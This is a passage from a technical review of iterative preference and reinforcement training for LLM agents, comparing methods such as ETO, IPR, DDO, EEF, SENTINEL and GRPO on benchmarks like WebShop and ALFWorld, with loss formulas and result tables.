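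After Agentic-DPO, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 41.4% of the time on retail tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, compared with 21.7% after cloning and 20.9% after ETO. ETO's results had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across training runs. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, reached 40.0%, but each training step took 13.6 times as long as a cloning step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO.

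The comparisons play a smaller part in this training than the name suggests, because the loss also includes a term for imitating the expert's action. In Chen and Yuille's analysis, the imitation term has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, and the comparison has a weight of at most 0.004. Without the imitation term, the 2-billion-parameter agent scored 72.5%, below the 83.4% it reached from imitation in several formats with no comparisons. Training on the comparisons alone did harm, as it did in ETO's step-level variant. Each round also adds more imitation, so the gains over plain imitation don't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

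### Whether step-level pairs prevent the decline

The published results favour a delay over a cure, at least when the tasks and expert trajectories stay fixed.

| Method and test | Best result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IPR, WebShop and InterCodeSQL | Round 4 | Lower in round 5 |
| IPR, unseen ALFWorld chores | Round 3 | Lower in rounds 4 and 5 |
| CSO, easiest GAIA questions | Round 2 | Unchanged in round 3 |
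| Agentic-DPO, 2-billion-parameter model | After several rounds | Overfitting |
| Agentic-DPO, 9-billion-parameter model | Round 1 | Mostly a plateau |

Wang and colleagues found a steeper fall when they reran IPR with Gemma-2-2B. On InterCodeSQL, IPR's score peaked at 52.4 with three sampled trajectories and dropped to 42.5 with five, below the cloned agent's 45.3. On WebShop, the score stayed at about 61 from four trajectories to five. They plot scores against the number of trajectories used in iterative training, which probably corresponds to the number of rounds.

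CSO's steady score in round three is encouraging, but it's too early to tell whether the score would decline in later rounds. IPR's score was also level between rounds two and three on the same GAIA questions, and on WebShop it didn't decline until round five.

IPR has more starting points than ETO, but these starting points and the chosen expert text stay the same in every round, so its preference pairs also begin to repeat.

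IPR's labels probably get worse as well. Suppose the agent's action differs from the expert's at 300 starting points. In an early round, half of those actions are real mistakes and half are equally good alternatives. If IPR catches every mistake and wrongly rejects 11% of the alternatives, about 10% of its pairs are wrong. In a later round, only 30 of the 300 actions are real mistakes, so the same error rate makes about half of the pairs wrong. In Fu and Xue's chat experiments, swapping 10% or 30% of the pairs made performance rise and then fall instead of improving steadily. IPR's labels are estimates, so they lack the protection that fixed scoring rules give ETO's. Worsening labels could explain IPR's late decline, though no one has measured their accuracy round by round.

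Agentic-DPO keeps the cloned agent as the reference model throughout training, yet its smallest model still overfitted. This is some evidence that a fixed reference is not enough to prevent overfitting, although with a very low beta, the reference constrained the agent only weakly.

CSO has the best chance of avoiding the decline because each round it takes its starting points from the agent's latest failures and gets new actions from the stronger model. Its training tasks are still fixed, so a capable enough agent would eventually run out of informative failures with CSO too. Running CSO and IPR for six or more rounds from the same cloned agent, and evaluating both on a test much larger than 40 questions, would show whether fresh starting points prevent the decline.

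## Adding new successes and new tasks

Using better failures in ETO doesn't change the stored success for each task or the list of tasks. A developer can add other successes at the same tasks to give the agent more solutions to learn from, or add tasks to give it new situations to practise in.

### When the agent's own successes can replace the expert's

ETO can run without expert trajectories if the model already succeeds at some of its tasks. Song and colleagues tested this on WebShop, sampling attempts at a temperature of 1.0 for variety. DPO alone made the untrained model worse. Training the model to imitate its own successes before running DPO raised its score from 17.9 to 51.2, with imitation accounting for 30.5 of the 33.3 points gained. DPO probably failed on its own because the better of an untrained model's two attempts is often poor too, and DPO can widen the gap in probability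 between them while making both less likely. Imitation directly raises the probability of complete purchases, which gives DPO successful behavior to refine.

The model's own successes were still a weak substitute for expert demonstrations, since the agent that started from its own successes finished 16 points below the one that started from the experts'. Whether the model has successes to learn from also depends on the environment. On ALFWorld, the same untrained model completed none of the test chores, so it would have had little or nothing to imitate.

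### Keeping several successful routes

ETO discards a task when the agent and the expert both succeed, because DPO trains on pairs with a winner and a loser. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) trains on several successes at once without ranking them by outcome. Ko, Lee and colleagues, in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (September 2026), give the example of an agent that has learned to buy a laptop charger only through a brand's page. If that page is blocked, the agent cannot buy the charger.

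DDO collects its data in three steps:

1. Take a successful trajectory from a large expert model and choose up to five points spread along it.
2. Restore the environment to each point and have the expert model propose up to three other actions.
3. Let the expert model finish the task after each action, and record whether it succeeds.

Each point then has a set of branches with the same history. A successful branch and a failed one form an ordinary DPO pair. For two successful branches *u* and *v*, the loss instead aims for a particular margin:

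$$m^* = (\alpha - 1)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for each branch, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The target keeps the reference model's preference between the two branches when $\alpha$ is 1, and gives them equal probability when $\alpha$ is 0. Ko and colleagues used 0.5. At that setting, if the reference model favours one search over another by 4 to 1, the target is 2 to 1 and $m^*$ is −0.69.

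With $p^* = \sigma(\beta m^*)$, the loss on the pair is

$$-\,p^* \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p^*) \log\big(1-\sigma(\beta m)\big)$$

This loss is lowest when the actual margin $m$ equals $m^*$, so training stops increasing the margin once it reaches that value. DDO still sets no such limit for pairs of a success and a failure, so it removes only part of the pressure to overfit.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on WebShop and two text games. In BabyAI, the agent moves around a grid and handles objects. In BabaIsAI, it solves puzzles by changing the rules. The last column shows the average number of different successful routes per attempt, so 0.40 means about eight different successful routes in 20 attempts at a task.

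| Agent | BabyAI success (%) | BabaIsAI success (%) | WebShop success (%) | Successful routes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 82 | 90 | 26 | 0.36 |
| DPO on the same branches | 84 | 94 | 26 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 92 | 99 | 36 | 0.40 |

DPO made the agent's successes less varied, while DDO made them more varied. The gains in success on the two games are based on 50 attempts at each of four tasks and are larger than chance would easily explain. On WebShop, the gain is only five purchases out of 50, and the count of routes is based on just three shopping instructions.

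Restoring a shared state produced much of the benefit, even without the new loss. When Ko and colleagues built DPO pairs from separately sampled attempts, the agent succeeded on 76% of BabyAI attempts and 78% of BabaIsAI attempts, lower rates than those of the cloned agent it started from. About four in five of those pairs compared actions in the first fifth of an attempt. When the pairs came from branches that started at restored states, the agent trained with the same loss succeeded on 84% and 94% of attempts, respectively.

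Imitating the extra successes alone made the agent worse. The cloned agent averaged 86% on the two games, but after training to copy every successful branch for as many updates as DDO, it averaged 64%. DDO reached 96%. The failed branches seem to have kept the agent accurate while it learned more routes.

DDO used a single stage of training, so these results don't show whether it delays a decline over several rounds. The expert model finishes every branch, so some routes marked as successful may be too hard for the small agent to complete. The method also can't help with a task that has no successful attempts, because every branch starts from an existing success.

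### Recovering useful steps from an expert's failures

ETO uses only tasks that have a high-scoring expert trajectory, so it skips those where the expert fails. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts with GPT-4's attempts at 11,338 WebShop tasks, only 4,106 of which succeeded. An agent that repeatedly imitated successes, first GPT-4's and then its own, still failed to solve about half of the training tasks.

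Their method, Exploring Expert Failures (EEF), looks for the useful part of a failed attempt. Suppose GPT-4 sees that every shirt on the first page of results is too expensive, moves to the next page, and later buys the wrong item. The agent never thinks of turning the page, but it might complete the purchase if it started on page two. EEF tests this directly:

1. Choose five states at equal intervals along each expert trajectory.
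2. Let the current agent try to finish the task from each state, and also from the beginning.
3. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later state, join the expert's steps up to that state to the agent's own ending. The result is a complete success at a task that had none.
4. If several such successes exist, keep the one with the fewest expert steps.
5. Train the agent to imitate it.

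EEF also teaches the agent to recover from mistakes. In one attempt, the expert, GPT-3.5, had to buy a black wall lamp, opened a table lamp by mistake, and went back to the search results. The agent could do this task from the beginning but not from the table lamp's page. When the agent succeeds from one state and fails from the next, EEF treats the expert's steps between them as harmful. It then looks for a success that passes through the bad state and trains only on the actions after that state, so the agent learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

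In most of the newly solvable WebShop tasks, the obvious product is wrong. The first page may show only the wrong shade of green, or a shampoo may come in 200 ml and 500 ml when the customer wants 250 ml. The agent then has to go to the next page or return to the search.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that Llama-3-8B completed with full success. The smaller WebShop set is a random quarter of the larger one.

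| Training | WebShop, 11,338 tasks | WebShop, 2,835 tasks | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of expert successes | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| ETO | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Imitation of own successes, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| EEF with GPT-4's attempts | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| EEF with GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's attempts | 62.0 | 50.0 | – |

The fairest comparison is with imitation from six attempts per task, because EEF also uses six runs. EEF leads by about 5 or 6 points in each column. Any one of these leads could be partly due to chance, but EEF is ahead in all three columns. An expert's attempts can be useful even if it isn't good at the task. Adding attempts by GPT-3.5, a weaker model that cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4, raised the scores again, though it also raised the number of runs per task to eleven.

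In this rerun, ETO did worse than plain cloning in all three columns. Lan and colleagues argue that ETO treats every step of a failed attempt as bad. The same criticism led others to compare single steps.

EEF judges each state from a single run, so luck affects which expert steps it keeps. These errors do little harm because every trajectory it imitates ended in success, so at worst the agent learns a few unnecessary steps. A mislabelled DPO pair does more harm because it trains the agent against a good action. EEF doesn't use preference pairs, but Lan and colleagues suggest using the recovered steps as the chosen side of pairs. That would let ETO include tasks it currently has to leave out because they lack a chosen side.

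### Generating tasks between rounds

Even with more successes, the agent still practises the same tasks. One proposed remedy for IPR's late decline was to have GPT-4 write more training tasks. *WebRL* was already doing something similar in 2024, building a changing curriculum for web agents. As *AutoGLM* (2024) describes it, a model rewrites the instructions that the agent failed, making them harder or simpler, and a critic model filters the results before the next phase.

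Several later systems aim new tasks at the agent's current weaknesses. *Agent-World* (2026) diagnoses the failures of each round and reruns its task generator on them. *GenEnv* (2025) trains the generator as well, rewarding it for tasks that match the agent's current ability. Three other studies compare new tasks with a fixed set, but none uses DPO, so they test the value of new tasks in general rather than in ETO's loop.

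#### Imitation over three rounds

*EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers the comparison closest in form to ETO's rounds. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to use software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. In each round, a larger model analyzed the agent's failures, adapted existing tasks to target them, and demonstrated solutions. The agent then imitated 2,400 demonstrations. A second agent trained for the same number of steps, but only on the demonstrations for the original tasks.

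| Benchmark and training tasks | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, fixed | 36.9 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| Toolathlon, new each round | 36.9 | 46.6 | 50.5 | 53.4 |
| MCPMark, fixed | 56.7 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| MCPMark, new each round | 56.7 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| MCP-Atlas, fixed | 61.0 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| MCP-Atlas, new each round | 61.0 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

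Nearly all the improvement came in the first round when the tasks were fixed, but with new tasks, scores rose in every round on all three benchmarks. The shortage explanation predicts this pattern, which appeared here without any preference loss.

However, the failures that guided the new tasks came from the same benchmark tasks that produced the scores, so some of the gain may disappear on other tasks. The new tasks also came with new demonstrations, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both. When Gao and colleagues kept the original tasks in the first round but still improved the demonstrations, the Toolathlon score fell from 46.6% to 42.4%, which suggests that the tasks mattered more.

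#### A rise and fall on fixed tasks

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, report a decline like ETO's in online reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on AppWorld, a simulated world of apps that an agent operates through code. When they trained the model on a fixed set of generated tasks, its success rate rose from 17% to 29% and then fell to 23%. When they added new tasks during training, it rose to 35%. The fall is only about ten of the 168 test tasks and could be partly noise, but a decline when training on fixed tasks doesn't seem to be limited to DPO.

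CoEvolve looks for three signs of weakness: tasks that the agent used to solve but now fails, tasks that it solves only sometimes, and rare patterns of action. A language model then explores the environment around these weaknesses and turns what it finds into new tasks. Untargeted exploration raised the best AppWorld score from 28.6% to 30.4%, while targeted exploration raised it to 35.7%. Ignoring forgotten tasks lowered the average score across AppWorld and a second benchmark by 4 points, more than ignoring either of the other two signs. ETO has no equivalent check for tasks that the agent has forgotten how to solve.

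#### Tasks that keep pace with the agent

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, give the clearest view of why fresh tasks help. Their customer-service agents make eight attempts at each task and learn from the difference between successes and failures, so a task teaches little if all eight attempts end the same way. SENTINEL, their system, responds to each outcome differently:

- If every attempt succeeds, it writes a harder version of the task.
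- If the agent never succeeds, it finds the step where the agent goes wrong and writes an easier task around that step. For example, an agent failed to handle a locked debit card because it wrongly said that express delivery of the new card was free. The easier task asks only for the new card.
- If results are mixed, it groups the failures by type and writes new tasks for each type.

In the airline domain, 73% of the groups of attempts at generated tasks included both successes and failures, compared with 45% for the original tasks. A DPO loop that pairs an agent's own attempts needs these mixed groups, so generating tasks could keep it supplied with pairs.

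Timing also mattered. When Wang and colleagues generated all the tasks before training, the agent mastered the easier ones and was left with the hardest. Late in training, 49% of its eight-attempt groups contained only failures, compared with 23% when tasks were generated during training.

| Tasks used in training | Banking tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Original only | 55.8 |
| 486 generated tasks, not aimed at failures | 58.3 |
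| Original, plus tasks generated once from early failures | 56.7 |
| Original, plus tasks generated throughout without studying failures | 55.8 |
| Original, plus tasks generated throughout from current failures | 60.8 |

Training on tasks built from current failures ranks highest, but the percentages are based on only 120 test attempts. The top method, SENTINEL, had six more successes than training on the original tasks, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test. SENTINEL also led in the retail and airline domains and with a smaller model in banking, so some real benefit is likely, but the ranking of the variants is much less certain.

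It takes less work to write the tasks in advance and choose among them later. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) keeps a pool of 1,573 generated tasks and picks those that resemble the agent's latest failures. It writes new ones only for categories that the pool covers poorly, such as map navigation. SENTINEL's results suggest that such a pool also has fewer useful tasks left as the agent improves.

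### Checking a generated task

Generated tasks must be solvable and have correct rewards, but language models often produce tasks that fail these requirements. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of tasks in unchecked web environments were feasible. Three rounds of automated repair raised this to 90.7%. Training on the unchecked environments worked poorly because many failures came from broken tasks rather than the agent's mistakes.

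Broken tasks become a bigger problem as the agent improves, because it will always fail them. The table applies those two feasibility rates to a weaker and a stronger agent.

| Agent's success rate on solvable tasks | Share of failures from broken tasks, unchecked | Share after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 17% |
| 85% | 88% | 41% |

Even after repair, two in five of the stronger agent's failures come from tasks that nobody could complete. A generator that targets failures would write more tasks based on these broken ones.

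For preference training, a wrong reward is probably worse than an impossible task. If every attempt at an impossible task scores zero, the task yields no preference pair and only wastes computing time. A faulty checker can make a bad attempt the preferred one in a pair, and in Fu and Xue's chat experiments, a small number of swapped pairs was enough to cause a decline.

It is safest to settle a task's solution before writing its instruction. *AutoGym* (2026) criticises earlier systems for writing the task before checking whether the environment contains a valid solution. *AutoGym* starts with a plan that fixes the possible solutions and the checks, then builds the environment from it. *LAM SIMULATOR* (2025) uses templates, each linked to the sequence of tool calls that gives the correct answer. Tasks made this way are reliable, but someone has to design the templates, which limits the variety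 of tasks.

Rewriting an existing task is easier, but the changed instruction may no longer match the old solution and tests (*Envs-FORGE*, 2026). If a developer changes "find the cheapest flight" to "find the cheapest direct flight" but doesn't update the checker, the checker will still reward booking the cheapest flight, even if it isn't direct. *Envs-FORGE* accepts a new environment only if a reference solution passes its tests. EvoMCP also checks that the tests reject a wrong result, which catches a checker that passes everything.

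SENTINEL combines several of these checks. A language model finds the relevant bank rules, creates the customer's records and writes the correct actions. The system then runs those actions on a fresh copy of the environment, and a separate reviewer checks that the rules allow only one correct outcome. In banking, 97 of 114 generation jobs passed. CoEvolve is less strict. It keeps a task if the proposed solution earns any reward, so some of its tasks may have no known full solution.

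New tasks aimed at an agent's failures would concentrate the rejected answers in a few areas, which could make the agent worse. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) used DPO on a dialogue model's failures, most of which came from a few subject areas, and the model got worse. The paper suggests that rejecting so many answers from one area made the model less likely to answer properly there. CoEvolve and SENTINEL both keep the original tasks in training, which should reduce this risk.

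### What each option costs and reaches

| Option | Main cost | What it adds | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own successes | Extra attempts | Solutions in the agent's own style | Tasks it never solves |
| DDO | A strong model and an environment that can restore states | Several routes to a known success | Tasks without a success |
| EEF | Six to eleven runs per task each round, and restorable states | Successes at listed tasks that the expert failed | Tasks that the agent fails from every expert state |
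| Generated tasks | A strong model to write tasks, and reliable checks | New situations and skills | Anything the generator can't build or check |

Restoring a state is easy in a simulator and often impossible on a live website, where a purchase or a sent email can't be undone. Where it is possible, it can greatly reduce the number of requests to the expert model. On the two text games, DDO needed 29 for each distinct successful route, compared with 65 when the expert started every attempt from the beginning.

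Generating tasks can take relatively little computing time. CoEvolve spent about 10% of its training time on it for AppWorld and 13% for its other benchmark. Building an environment that can create new starting conditions and score the results takes more effort. WebShop is an easy case because a developer could add some of its unused instructions between rounds before generating any new tasks.

In ETO's loop, each new task would also need a successful attempt to pair with the agent's failure. The checks can supply part of that attempt, because a verified task usually comes with a working solution. SENTINEL's solutions are only lists of tool calls, so a stronger model would have to carry them out in full conversations, which could then serve as the chosen side of the pairs. EvoMCP already produces complete demonstrations, so its tasks could be used for ETO's pairs almost unchanged.

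## Anchoring the model or switching to online training

If the preference pairs are fixed, a developer can still change how the agent trains on them. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss prevents some of the worst damage, and changing the reference model or starting point limits how far the agent drifts over several rounds. Online reinforcement learning replaces the stored pairs with fresh attempts throughout training. It now produces much higher scores than ETO did, but it also runs short of useful attempts.

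### Imitating the chosen side during preference training

DPO can widen the margin while the successful trajectory becomes less likely. An imitation term counters this by penalising any fall in the success's own probability. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* brought this combination to repeated training on reasoning problems, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{|e_w|}$$

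Here $m$ is the margin, $|e_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the imitation term. The paper used $\alpha = 1$. The table shows Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, after one round.

| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Imitating the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Imitating the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
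| DPO with the imitation term | 73.1 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen solutions before DPO did not have the same effect as training it to imitate them during DPO. Under DPO alone, the chosen solutions became less likely as training went on, especially when the model had imitated them first. When an imitation term was added to the DPO loss, they became more likely. Imitation without DPO raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

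The term did not increase the supply of pairs, and the gains still levelled off by the fourth round. The last two rounds used a sampling temperature of 1.3, up from 0.8, in the hope of still getting enough wrong answers.

The best evidence from agents is an ablation by Xiong and colleagues. Their IPR loss combines two kinds of comparison with a term that trains the model to imitate the successful trajectory.

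| Average reward | Cloned agent | IPR without imitation | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 60.2 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| InterCodeSQL | 54.9 | 31.7 | 61.3 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 67.2 | 64.9 | 74.7 |

Removing the term did more harm than removing either kind of pair. Without it, the InterCodeSQL agent's score fell more than 40% below the cloned agent's. Xiong and colleagues reason that an agent has far fewer right actions than wrong ones, so making one wrong action less likely doesn't ensure that the agent picks a right one instead.

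ETO has no imitation term, though, and it scored 57.2 on InterCodeSQL. One likely reason is its lower learning rate. IPR's was 10 to 50 times as high, so each update moved the agent much further. If the ablation kept IPR's learning rate, it shows that DPO needs an anchor at that rate, but DPO at a lower rate may need one less.

#### How strong the term really is

The same value of $\alpha$ can have very different effects. DPO raises the chosen trajectory's log-probability with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is 0.05 at the start of a round when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the reasoning loss, the imitation term has a strength of $1/|e_w|$, or 0.005 for a solution of 200 tokens. The imitation term is therefore a tenth as strong as DPO at first, and the two become about equal once the margin $m$ reaches 30.

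IPR's published formula doesn't divide by length, so its imitation term has a strength of 1, which is 4 to 20 times the initial strength of its whole-trajectory comparisons, depending on beta. As written, IPR is therefore mainly imitation, with comparisons as a correction. Developers should check whether their training software averages over tokens before copying a value of $\alpha$ from a paper. In the TRL library, $\alpha$ is called `rpo_alpha`, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an example that sets it to 1.0 with beta at 0.1.

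The imitation term's pull also doesn't weaken as the margin grows. This protects the successes, but it makes the agent copy the same expert text in every round. That may be why the term only delays overfitting. IPR used it throughout, and its performance still declined in round five.

### When comparisons add to imitation

Although imitation contributes so much, comparing successes with failures can also help, and *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) proves when. The paper contrasts exact imitation of an agent's successes with a loss that combines imitation and success-failure comparisons. Its proofs assume unlimited attempts and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. The results apply to DPO only by analogy, because the paper's comparisons stop having an effect once the margin reaches a chosen target, whereas DPO's never quite do.

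Take an agent that makes a single decision between two searches and picks each half the time. Search A leads to success 90% of the time and search B 30% of the time, so the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If it imitates its successes, it will choose each search in proportion to

$$\pi^+(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)}{\sum_{b}\pi_0(b)\,Q(b)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original agent and $Q$ is each search's success rate. The agent now picks A 75% of the time and succeeds 75% of the time. It still picks B fairly often because B sometimes works.

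The failures contain information that the successes lack, since seven out of eight failures come from B. With an imitation weight of 5 and a target margin of at least 2, Sarangi and Sinha's combined loss makes the agent pick A 87.5% of the time, which raises its success rate to 82.5%.

Their theorem generalises this example. For single decisions, the combination is at least as good as imitation if the imitation weight and target margin are both large enough. It is strictly better whenever the actions that can succeed have different success rates.

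The target margin matters because B sometimes succeeds by chance where A fails, and training on those misleading pairs moves the agent towards B. If the target is too low, the correct pairs reach it early and stop changing the agent, while the misleading pairs continue to move it towards B. In this example, any target below log 3 (about 1.1) leaves the agent worse off than imitation alone.

If each action either always succeeds or always fails, exactly imitating the successes already gives a perfect agent, so adding comparisons can't improve it. A mathematics checker meets this condition because it always gives the same complete solution the same mark. Yet adding comparisons to imitation raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.2% to 73.1%. That gain must come from something the theorem doesn't account for, such as a limited number of samples or imperfect imitation.

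#### Why the guarantee fails over several steps

Sarangi and Sinha also construct a task of up to two steps in which imitation alone beats every version of the combined loss. With their free parameter set to 0.1, most attempts start with a choice between acting at once, which succeeds 90% of the time, and moving on to a second decision. In the second decision, one action always succeeds and the other always fails, and the untrained agent picks the right one only 10% of the time.

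Moving on therefore looks like a mistake in the comparisons, which are based on what the old agent did next. Imitating the successes teaches the agent to get the second decision right every time, so moving on becomes the better choice, but the comparisons keep training the agent to avoid it.

From the fork, imitation alone succeeds 91.0% of the time. Adding comparisons, with an imitation weight of 20 and a high target margin, lowers this to 90.6%. The full construction includes a second starting point, where comparisons can help, so that the result holds for every setting. Averaged over both starting points, the loss is about 0.05 percentage points. The example proves that the guarantee can fail, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss.

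It does support collecting fresh attempts. Once the agent handles the second decision well, new attempts will show that moving on is a good choice, but training on the old pairs will still discourage it.

One of their results does cover tasks with several steps. If the loss measures how far the agent has changed from its starting version, as DPO's does, exact training never leaves the agent worse than it started. ETO's agents fell below the cloned agent they started from on ALFWorld, so the cause is probably something the theory leaves out: the small number of pairs, their repeated use, weights shared between situations, or DPO's lack of a target margin.

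Sarangi and Sinha also trained a small search-engine model on rewards between 0 and 1. Imitation raised an early checkpoint's average reward from 0.530 to 0.647, and their combined loss raised it to 0.684. DPO with an imitation term reached only 0.527. They chose their own loss from a grid of 45 settings, which may have favoured it, and retrieval is very different from agent tasks. Still, adding imitation to DPO doesn't guarantee a better result than imitation alone.

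### Changing the reference or the starting point

Resetting the reference model lets DPO push again on contrasts that the agent has already learned. Fu and Xue replace the reset with a blend of all the models so far, including the one from before preference training. The blend averages their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t = 1$$

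Here $\theta_t$ holds the weights of the model from round *t*. The TPMM-DPO method keeps those models frozen and learns only the shares $\alpha_t$, choosing them so that the blended model favours the chosen answers over the rejected ones. A bonus for spreading the shares stops the blend from collapsing onto a single model. Removing the bonus lowered the final win rate from 68.4% to 63.0%.

The table shows round three of the chat experiment. The first column is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano, and the other two are win rates against the model from before preference training.

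| Reference model | Against GPT-4.1-nano, 10% of pairs swapped | Against the earlier model, 10% swapped | Against the earlier model, none swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round's model | 23.4 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| Simple average | 31.6 | 63.7 | – |
| Learned shares | 38.8 | 68.4 | 70.8 |

The gap between 38.8 and 23.4 comes from data with deliberately wrong labels. With correct labels, the blended reference still did about 7 points better, so it does more than compensate for labelling errors. But with 70% of the pairs swapped, the blended version also got worse from round to round.

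Blending should also help with repeated pairs, but Fu and Xue didn't test this because they built new pairs each round. Suppose the last round widened a pair's margin by 30, and the blended reference is about halfway between the latest agent and the previous reference. If training continues from the latest agent with beta at 0.1, the pair starts the new round with a margin of about 15 and a weight of 0.18. Fully resetting the reference to the latest agent would give a weight of 0.50, and keeping the old reference would give 0.05.

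#### Restarting from the original model

A more drastic option is to discard the trained weights after each round and keep only the data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson et al., 2026) compared this with continuing to train the previous round's model, using personality traits in chat models such as superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone. After a first round that taught the trait, each DPO round used the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's answers as rejected.

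The traits reliably grew stronger when training continued from the previous round's model, and in some runs they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. The one exception was a setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, where the trait grew until the second round and then stopped.

Both versions passed data from one round to the next, so the build-up came mostly from carrying over the weights. An agent trained from the previous round's weights could build up an accidental habit in the same way, such as always opening the first search result. Such problems may be hard to see in a general quality score. In one DPO run, the average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth round, but coherence scores from a GPT-4o-mini judge showed only a limited drop.

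The comparison does not show whether restarting preserves useful skills, because the chosen answers in these experiments were more typical of the latest model than the rejected ones but no better. For ETO, restarting would mean returning to the cloned agent each round and training on pairs from the latest attempts, perhaps with the earlier pairs added. This would limit the total drift to what one round allows, but the agent would have to relearn everything it had gained since cloning. A single extra run from the saved cloned agent would show whether limiting the drift is worth the relearning.

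### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a small batch of tasks, trains on the results once or a few times, and then makes new attempts with its updated weights. The aim is to increase the average reward *J*, whose gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(e)\sum_{j}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

where $R(e)$ is the reward for attempt *e*, and $h_j$ is everything before action $a_j$. Each action in an attempt becomes more likely in proportion to the attempt's reward. Because the attempts come from the current agent, training doesn't keep pushing against failures that the agent has stopped producing, as ETO does by its third pass.

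Raw rewards make this estimate noisy, so most methods compare each reward with what the agent usually earns. PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the usual reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic, which saves memory, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The agent instead makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage:

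$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails therefore rarely give a useful group, just as they rarely give a preference pair when pairs are built from the agent's own attempts. GRPO also has no expert trajectory to use instead. Graded rewards ease the problem, since eight WebShop purchases can all earn less than full reward and still receive different scores.

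#### From weak baseline to leading method

Online training looked unpromising in the original ETO experiments. The PPO baseline scored 64.2 on WebShop, about a point above cloning. On ALFWorld, PPO cut the score from 60.0 to 22.1 on seen chores and from 67.2 to 29.1 on unseen ones. Song and colleagues attributed the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, made worse by ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward.

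The reward was probably a large part of the problem. Later in 2024, Xiong and colleagues gave PPO estimated rewards for individual steps, and the agent trained this way scored 69.4 on unseen chores, slightly above the cloned agent.

Those results are now out of date. *Distill Until Divergence* (Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports the following success rates for Qwen2.5 models. ETRO, the paper's own method, adds step-level guidance to GRPO.

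| Model size | ALFWorld unseen, GRPO (%) | ALFWorld unseen, ETRO (%) | WebShop, GRPO (%) | WebShop, ETRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 65.7 | 79.1 | 62.0 | 80.8 |
| 3 billion | 75.0 | 93.3 | 64.4 | 83.0 |
| 7 billion | 81.2 | 97.0 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ETO's Llama-2-7B agent completed 72.4% of unseen chores and made a perfect purchase on 37.5% of WebShop tasks. Even the smallest model in the table makes perfect purchases far more often. Newer base models account for some of the difference, so the table doesn't measure the benefit of online training alone. Huang and Zhu took the GRPO scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning the method, which makes the gap between GRPO and ETRO less certain.

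GRPO shares a weakness with ETO in that it gives every step of a failed attempt the same negative advantage. ETRO adds finer guidance. After each failure, a separate model looks for the first serious mistake the agent never corrected, then writes general advice on how to do the task and specific advice on how to avoid that mistake. ETRO measures how much the advice changes the probability of each word the agent wrote, and uses that change as an extra training signal. The general advice applies to the steps before the mistake, the specific advice applies to the mistake itself, and later steps get only the ordinary GRPO signal.

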